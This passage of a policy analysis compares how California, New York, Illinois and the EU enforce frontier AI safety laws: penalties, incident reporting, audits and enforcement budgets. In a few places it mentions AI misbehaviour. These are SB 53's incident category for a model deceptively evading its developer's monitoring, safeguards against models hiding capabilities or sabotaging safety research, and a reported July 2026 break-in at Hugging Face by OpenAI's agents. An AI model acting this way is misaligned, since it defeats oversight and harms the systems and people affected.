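Cities and counties cannot enforce SB 53, and the law also bars them from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The ban covers any such rule adopted since January 1, 2025, nine months before Newsom signed the law.

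Not all of California's AI laws have a single enforcer. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, deals with telling people when AI has created or altered an image, video or recording. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue a company that breaks it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A winning enforcer also recovers its legal costs, which matters to a small city office.

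Because SB 942's penalty accrues daily, one continuing breach costs $1 million after 200 days and about $1.8 million after a year. A company that mislabels pictures for a year could owe more than a developer that breaks its catastrophic-risk framework once. The legislature included a daily penalty in SB 942 but not in SB 53's penalty section, which weakens the argument that each day of a model's release is a new violation of SB 53.

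AB 2013, by contrast, has no enforcement clause. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used to train their systems. Anyone who wanted to enforce it would have to use a general statute, most likely the unfair competition law, which district attorneys can also invoke. AB 2013 may therefore have the most potential enforcers of the three laws, even though it demands the least of developers.

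The case for a single enforcer is stronger for SB 53 than for the other two laws. Each developer's framework is different, and prosecutors could interpret the same sentence differently. Few city attorneys could assess a test for biological weapons risk. The drawback is that nobody else can seek penalties if the attorney general is too busy, too cautious or on good terms with the industry.

### Incident reports go to another office

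Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes and also runs the state's cybersecurity center. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

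Few events qualify. SB 53 lists four:

- somebody dies or suffers bodily injury because an outsider gained access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or altered or copied them;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or suffers bodily injury;
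- a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth item can be reportable before anyone is hurt. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require an incident report until the theft had injured someone. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under this law would depend mainly on whether its agents had used the kind of deception that item describes.

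Large developers also send the emergency office summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use. They do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. Only office staff with a specific need to know can see the summaries.

The weak point is the link between the two offices. The emergency office may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the law doesn't require it to. Before sharing them, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Failing to report an incident is one of the four punishable breaches, but the office that knows whether a report arrived can't sue. The offices can solve this by contacting each other, but only if someone thinks to do so.

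The attorney general receives reports directly from employees, but SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protected group, so, as the committee points out, the law does not protect outside testers and auditors. They are among the people most likely to know that a developer has skipped a test.

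Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must report annually to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information, so readers will learn how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported them. This protects trade secrets, and it also means the reports can't damage a particular firm's reputation. California's Department of Technology must separately recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers.

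### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the Legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the committee's account, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have written regulations and set standards for audits. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors to check their compliance.

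SB 1047 would have given the attorney general much more power. The office could have demanded unredacted copies of developers' safety records and asked courts for injunctions, damages and attorney's fees. Penalties would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offenses. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat offense.

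Under SB 53, a developer can face penalties for breaking a promise, such as a commitment to run a test, even if no one is hurt. In this respect the law goes further than SB 1047, whose heavy penalties applied when a model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that skipped a promised test without hurting anyone might have escaped those penalties.

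In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he supported enforcement, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." He then commissioned a group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

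SB 53 grew out of that report, but legislators repeatedly narrowed it before passage. Besides dropping the audits and cutting the cap, they raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and added the exception for good-faith statements. They also limited several categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. The single cap replaced an earlier version's tiers of penalties, which varied with the gravity of the violation.

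The amendments made violations less likely to be detected, which may do more damage than the lower penalty cap, though the cap has received the most attention. Audits would have found undisclosed breaches, contractors could have reported them, and a wider definition of incidents would have covered near misses. Without these provisions, the attorney general has to rely on published documents, a small group of protected employees, and subpoenas.

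The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected, writing jointly that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive. They asked for a cure period of at least 60 days, which the enacted penalty section does not include. Their fear of heavy fines for trivial errors seems overstated, since the fine must reflect the severity of the violation. Their point about scope was better, because a small company can build a dangerous model, as they said the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and a revenue threshold leaves such companies with lighter duties.

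Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that without it developers might cut back their safety programs to compete. If that is right, complying requires little change from these firms today, and even a small penalty could be enough to keep them from abandoning their current practices. This reasoning weakens as competition gives firms more to lose from a delay.

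### Eight posts and a small budget for experts

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, told legislators in 2025 that it could not enforce SB 53 with its existing funding. The department estimated that enforcement would cost $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, according to the California Legislature's fiscal analysis, *SB 53*. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff in the Consumer Protection Section: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries.

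In the governor's budget for 2026–27, the department formally requested eight permanent posts, at $2,204,000 in the first year and $2,137,000 in each later year, according to the Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). The emergency office asked for two posts and $618,000 a year to handle incident reports. Legislators had no estimate of the emergency office's costs when they passed SB 53 because late amendments had created them, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

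The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6 on Public Safety's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* lists both requests as "Approve as Budgeted", but the plan is the position of one chamber's majority, not the final budget. California's fiscal year starts in July, so even if approved, the request would cover no staff for the law's first six months, when the first public allegation of a breach was made.

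The eight posts are about one in 760 of the department's 6,093. But the law may cover only five to ten developers, and even with ten there would be almost one employee per firm, which is more than many regulators have.

The department's plans for illegal online gambling cases are a better guide to what eight people can do. It asked for two lawyers and a secretary to pursue those cases, and expects the three of them to handle one or two at a time, each taking about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle perhaps three to five at a time. But the SB 53 team also has to review employees' complaints and write the annual report, and a frontier developer can probably afford better lawyers than an online casino. The team might therefore complete only a few contested cases in a governor's term.

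Technical skill is even scarcer. The $2.2 million includes $250,000 for outside consultants. In a separate request for enforcing social media warning labels, the department expected computer science experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour or more. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one expert's time. That could cover a careful review of one disputed test, but not routine checks of every developer's releases. For now, the budget makes selective enforcement more likely, at least for breaches that require an engineer to detect.

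The department has acknowledged this weakness. When it asked for four posts to enforce the California AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 law extended to online platforms and camera makers, it said it lacked the legal and technical resources to detect violations at the scale required. Funding for those posts is also less secure than funding for SB 53's staff, who are paid from the state's general budget. The Transparency Act's staff would be paid from a fund that collects penalties from consumer protection cases. The state borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years, and the Senate subcommittee's agenda projects that the fund's balance will fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by 2026–27.

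SB 69 would have addressed the shortage directly by requiring a permanent AI team. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) reports the department's estimate that the bill would require 28 posts across several divisions, plus consultants, at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year afterward. Two committees had approved the bill with no votes against it. It stalled nine days after the hearing on its cost, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025). The posts requested for SB 53 and the Transparency Act total 12, fewer than half the number SB 69 would have provided.

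Bonta went ahead with a smaller version. His office planned the technical hires that Jenner & Block described and announced an AI unit in February 2026. A unit like this could serve the whole department, including lawyers who work on fraud or children's safety, so it would have to divide its time between SB 53 and other work.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. Its complaint against OpenAI concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which serves as OpenAI's safety framework.

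The two sides disagree about what triggers the framework's special safeguards. Nolan reported that these are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project considered the "high" rating enough. OpenAI said the risk had to occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. That wording comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model, and was meant to clarify the framework's intent.

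OpenAI weakened its position by publishing the clarification alongside the model, because explaining a rule on the day it relied on the explanation invites suspicion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. None of these organizations is neutral, since the Midas Project supported SB 53, Encode helped sponsor it, and OpenAI had a product to sell.

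SB 53 may have given OpenAI an easier defense than the one it used. A developer can change its framework at any time, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On its face, this lets a company weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. OpenAI insisted instead that it had only clarified the existing text. If a court decided that the clarification was a material change, it would then have to decide whether OpenAI had published the modified framework and a justification in time.

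Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, someone has to establish whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The company said that its tests and internal experts, including a safety advisory group, had found no such capability, but it admitted that it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's lawyers could argue about the framework's wording on their own, but to challenge the finding on autonomy they would need subpoenaed test records and engineers who could judge whether the substitute tests were adequate.

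A charge of making a false statement would be harder to prove than a charge of breaking the framework. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. If the framework really was ambiguous, the company can say that it chose a reasonable reading in good faith, which the exception to the false-statement charge protects. The penalty section has no such exception for breaking the framework.

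If a court treated the release as a single violation, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million, less than half of what the SB 53 team costs in a year. Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of the breach, but the penalty section mentions only severity.

Attorney General Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating, so little is known about what he did next. The office could have opened and closed an inquiry without the public hearing about it. Because the Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty, it also cannot force the office to answer. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on the unfair competition law, which allowed him to seek an injunction, a remedy missing from SB 53's penalty section.

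## New York and Illinois divide oversight from prosecution

New York and Illinois modeled their frontier AI laws on California's SB 53, so developers have similar duties in all three states. The laws differ mainly in enforcement. California's emergency office mostly receives reports, but New York and Illinois each have an oversight body that registers large developers, charges them for its costs and can fine them over missing paperwork. Penalties for more serious violations still require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

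### What New York's office can do on its own

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless federal efforts to override state AI laws block it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will implement it.

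Summaries of the law disagree about who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) says the office handles oversight and the attorney general handles enforcement. The statute mostly supports PYMNTS's account, although the office can impose one kind of fine itself.

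That fine concerns registration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices, its contact people and, if the company is privately held, every owner of at least 5 percent. The office also charges large developers a share of its running costs. If a developer doesn't file, files false information or doesn't pay, the office can hold a hearing, fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false, and collect the unpaid charges.

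A year of these fines totals $365,000, which a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than ten minutes. The attorney general could probably sue as well, because failing to transmit a required document is one of the breaches that carry the larger penalty. But the office cannot fine a developer for skipping a promised safety test, and the act does not authorize it to order the test or block the model's release.

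The attorney general handles breaches of that kind and can sue a large developer for the same four breaches as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalty section covers only large developers and allows only monetary penalties.

The office's strongest power is adopting regulations to implement the act. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the act itself requires. Suppose it required developers to submit, for each new model, a list of the tests promised in their frameworks and the date staff ran each one. The developer that skipped its cyberattack test would have to admit this or submit a false list, and the attorney general could seek a penalty in either case. A developer might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond what the act authorizes, but the act's wording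 is broad.

New York also requires more precise frameworks. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A framework that said "we seldom use outside evaluators" would be harder to defend in New York, and the office could specify by rule how much detail is enough.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Every three months, they also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state.

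All this information comes from the developers. The act gives the office no power to inspect a company or subpoena its records. The department has such powers over banks and insurers under other laws, but an AI company would surely contest their use against it. The act also has no whistleblower section, so an employee who wants to report a skipped test must rely on the state's general protections.

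### Why the penalties fell and a financial regulator took charge

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The new amounts more likely reflect the decision to align the law with California's SB 53, which also has a $1 million cap, than Hochul's objection to the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that she objected that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Heavy fines for breaking vague duties do look unfair, but her objection was a reason to define the duties more clearly and doesn't explain the new amounts.

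New York did keep a higher cap for repeat violations, but the act doesn't define "subsequent." A developer might skip a promised test, publish a deficient transparency report and make a false statement about complying. If a court counted one first violation and two subsequent ones, the maximum penalty would be $7 million. That could deter a developer that would save $5 million through the violations, if its chance of having to pay were above 71 percent. If a violation counts as subsequent only after a court has penalized an earlier one, the maximum is $3 million, as in California.

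The act contains no explanation of why a financial regulator should supervise AI developers, but its provisions resemble bank regulation. Firms register, disclose their main owners, pay for their own supervision and follow rules that the regulator can update. The Department of Financial Services already does this kind of work. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the state chose for AI incidents.

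The office will still have to hire AI specialists, and charging developers should make that easier. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. The office would also depend less on the state's general budget than California's enforcers do. But the charges cover the department's costs of administering the act, and the act sets aside no money for the attorney general's lawyers.

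### Illinois sends incident reports to both bodies

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins only in January 2028.

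The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security oversees developers. Like New York's office, it registers them, charges them for its costs and can fine them $1,000 a day over their disclosure statements, but it lacks that office's general power to write rules.

Only the Illinois attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which have the same limits of $1 million and $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly directed the money into a fund for the attorney general's court-ordered and voluntary compliance projects, which may give the office a modest financial reason to bring cases.

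Illinois avoids the weak connection between California's two offices by requiring developers to report each critical safety incident to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Both must review the report, and the attorney general, who can sue, therefore knows whether it arrived. Employees who work on safety can also report breaches through the attorney general's existing hotline for workplace complaints. The summaries of risks from internal use still go only to the agency.

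| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Emergency services office | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Fines the oversight body can impose | None | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |
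| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty the attorney general can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

### How an Illinois audit works

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety.

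The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and public statements. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published complete transparency reports and described its compliance truthfully. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The law doesn't require the auditor to test any model or to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it, except for any promises about incidents that the developer made in its framework.

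This kind of audit could well expose the skipped cyberattack test. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, and the developer would have difficulty explaining away a missing test log. The developer can slow the work by requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying.

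The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer "substantially complied", which lists any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It might argue that revealing a gap in its cyberattack testing would endanger cybersecurity, but it would have to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

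Only the developer and the auditor are sure to see the full report. The agency and the attorney general can ask for access, but the same redactions apply. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the attorney general might obtain it with an investigative subpoena issued under another law. Legislators seem to have expected this, because they exempted unredacted reports and auditors' notes in the state's possession from public records requests.

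The law penalizes a developer for failing to have the audit done, but it doesn't fine the developer for a critical report or require it to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the report describes a breach, such as a broken promise in the framework, the attorney general can sue but must prove the breach. By the time of the report, the developer may also have gained what it wanted. If it released a model in February without first running a test it had promised, and the auditor visited the following January, the finding would come about 11 months after the release.

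### How far audits can replace investigators

Audits would greatly widen coverage. In the earlier example of eight developers with two duties each, two deep investigations chosen at random had an 11 percent chance of catching a given breach. Suppose instead that each developer's auditor has a 50 percent chance of finding a breach and the attorney general wins a case over every finding. The penalty needed to deter a developer from saving $5 million then falls from $44 million to $10 million. That is still ten times Illinois's maximum for a first violation, so deterrence would also require lost customers or a court order that delays a product.

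The 50 percent figure depends on auditors looking hard and reporting frankly, and the way they are paid discourages both. Their fees are banned from depending on results, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The market may have only five to ten clients, and an auditor with three of them would lose a third of its clients by offending one. If auditors became so lenient that their published reports exposed fewer than about 11 percent of breaches, two random state investigations would do better.

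An examiner may depend on a developer for more than fees. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Another examiner could not have repeated the work cheaply without OpenAI's help, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased. The credits alone exceed the $250,000 a year that California's attorney general requested for outside experts on SB 53.

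Business opponents of AI audits argue that they are premature. According to the meeting-summary site Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators considering AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, that the field lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for evaluating auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would produce inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could build the same confidence in AI. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which also campaigns for AI safety laws, said that the alternative to audits is that "the AI companies grade their own homework", according to the website anintent.

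The Chamber's objection is strong when an auditor must judge whether a test for biological weapons risk is any good, because experts disagree about how to run such tests. But Illinois mostly asks auditors to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and the objection is much weaker there.

The comparison with financial auditing also supports the critics. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. After Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean audits, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Illinois has no such body for AI auditors. The state could have reduced the conflict of interest by having its emergency agency assign auditors and pay them from the fees it already collects from developers.

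### California's rules for auditors

California is building a system to vet auditors, although SB 53 doesn't require audits. Newsom signed two bills on the subject on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an auditor. Auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess but, as in Illinois, may not tie payment to results. Each must report yearly on its methods, its funding and any changes in how it handles conflicts of interest.

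The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary. No developer has to hire a designated auditor, and the state doesn't endorse the models they assess. A developer might hire one anyway because a court hearing a suit over harm caused by AI can consider an audit that met the state's standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Legislators also dropped a more ambitious plan to create an Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which was in the draft described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*.

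AB 1405 is stricter. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may offer or conduct audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage leniency toward a future employer.

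Supervising auditors may cost more than enforcing the frontier law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, at least twice what the attorney general requested to enforce SB 53. Registration fees should cover part of the cost, but if there are few auditors, high fees could drive some away.

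The two laws make more sense as preparation for compulsory audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step toward audit requirements. Illinois's first audits begin a year before California's register has to open, so the first auditors of frontier developers may work without any state checking their qualifications in advance.

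### Evidence in one office and lawsuits in another

Separating oversight from prosecution lets a state build expertise without waiting for a lawsuit. An engineer at New York's office who reads every developer's risk summaries each quarter could notice that one company had stopped mentioning cyberattacks. A lawyer who first opened the file after an accident would lack that familiarity with the earlier summaries.

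The supervisor may not pass on what it learns, though. New York's office "shall consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, but has no duty to send them and no deadline. When deciding, it can take trade secrets into account, and it may worry that developers will share less once a report has led to a lawsuit. The attorney general could issue a subpoena, but would need to know what to ask for.

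Routine contact can also weaken a later case. If the office reads a vague framework and raises no objection, the developer may believe that it complies. If the attorney general then sues over a false claim of compliance, the developer can cite the office's silence as evidence that its claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The office and the attorney general could prevent this by agreeing on how to interpret a framework before the office comments on it.

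Illinois avoids much of the problem with incident reports by sending them to both the agency and the attorney general, which creates almost no extra work for developers. The attorney general still has to find someone who can interpret the reports. The agency's fees could pay for engineers, but the law doesn't require the agency to lend those engineers to the attorney general's lawyers.

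## The European Union moves from national authorities to a central AI Office

In European Union data protection, the authority of one member state leads each company's cross-border cases, whereas the European Commission is the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models. Complaints about the data protection system are a large part of the argument for supervising these models centrally.

### How Ireland came to lead the largest privacy cases

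The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over information about them and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Every member state has its own data protection authority, but a company operating across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main European office. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their cases.

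If a user in Germany complains about Instagram, the German authority passes the complaint to the Irish one. The Irish authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time. The Irish authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling, and the company can appeal.

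The WhatsApp case went through all these steps. In December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether the company had told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other authorities objected. In July 2021 the board found additional breaches, told the Irish authority to take account of the whole Facebook group's turnover, and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. In September 2021, 33 months after the investigation began, the Irish authority announced a final fine of €225 million.

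Other authorities forced higher fines in several Irish cases:

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, targeted advertising (announced in 2023) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

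This check is seriously limited because other authorities can object only once there is a draft. They can raise a low fine but cannot speed up an investigation that has not yet produced a draft. In urgent cases they can act alone on their own territory for up to three months.

### The bottleneck charge and Ireland's reply

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said in 2021 that Ireland had become the bottleneck in European enforcement. By the council's count, 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because Ireland collects a large share of its corporate tax from foreign companies, including those its authority supervises.

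The Irish authority replied that the critics had counted selectively. By its own figures, it had concluded about 60 percent of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority between 2018 and 2021. Both numbers can be right, since an authority can settle many small complaints while its largest inquiries remain unfinished. The Irish authority also argued that rich companies contest every step, so a hurried decision would fail in court. Its staff grew from about 30 in 2014 to over 200 in 2024, and by mid-2025 it had imposed over €4 billion in fines, more than any other authority.

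That total is weaker evidence for Ireland than it looks. In the four cases in the table, the draft fines came to at most about €86 million, while the final fines came to more than €1.6 billion. Objections from other authorities therefore account for at least €1.5 billion of Ireland's total. Companies have also appealed the largest fines, and most of the money remains uncollected.

The argument about delay is more evenly balanced. The complaint behind Meta's €1.2 billion fine dates from 2013, but the dispute went to the EU's highest court twice, which was outside the Irish authority's control. EU legislators have since adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, which will apply from 2027. The limit will normally be 15 months, with an extension for complex cases.

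### Italy acts alone against OpenAI

OpenAI at first had no office in the EU, so the lead-authority system did not cover it and any national authority could act against it. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

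The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Italian authority announced that OpenAI must pay €15 million. It said OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about it, and had failed to report a data breach. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

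Italy's emergency order therefore changed the product within weeks, but its fine had brought in nothing after three years. By the time of the fine, OpenAI had also opened an Irish office, and the Italian authority referred any continuing breaches to the Irish authority. The case supports having several enforcers, since one acted while the others were still considering what to do. It also shows the risk, because a single national office took on a technically and legally new case and lost.

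### Which body supervises models and which supervises products

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many kinds of tasks. A system, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, is a product that uses a model. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most systems.

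A 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved part of the boundary between national authorities and the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the proposal gave the Office exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms. The original Act had already let the Office monitor the first group, but not exclusively. Under the resulting division, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office also covers AI in very large search engines and systems from a company in the same group as the model's developer. The European Commission said it wanted to reduce "governance fragmentation" for developers.

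The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model behind it. If a German company builds a hiring program on the same model, a German authority supervises the program. If the program fails because of a defect in the model, the German authority would need the Office's help, because it can ask the Commission to use the Commission's powers over the model's developer but cannot use those powers itself.

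The Office and national authorities also share responsibility for rules on transparency and prohibited practices, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent has applied since December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

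Much of the national authorities' work will start later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. For now, the largest test of the Act is therefore enforcement by the AI Office in Brussels.

### From a request for records to a ban on sale

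The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, have the heaviest duties. Article 55 requires them to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

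Under this duty to test, the Commission could argue that the developer that skipped its cyberattack test had failed to evaluate the model properly, whatever the developer had publicly promised. In California, the attorney general would have to show that the developer broke its own framework.

The Office could begin by using its power under Article 91 to demand documents and other information, including the test logs, the risk assessment and an explanation of any missing results. A developer that had no logs would have to admit it or risk a fine for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer.

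The Office may next evaluate the model under Article 92 if it cannot judge compliance from the documents. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint such experts and demand access to the model through software connections or its source code. In this case, the Office could run the skipped cyberattack test itself, a power that none of the American state enforcers has under their frontier laws.

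If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require corrective measures under Article 93. It could order the developer to complete the test and add safeguards. In extreme cases, it could restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission orders any measure, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

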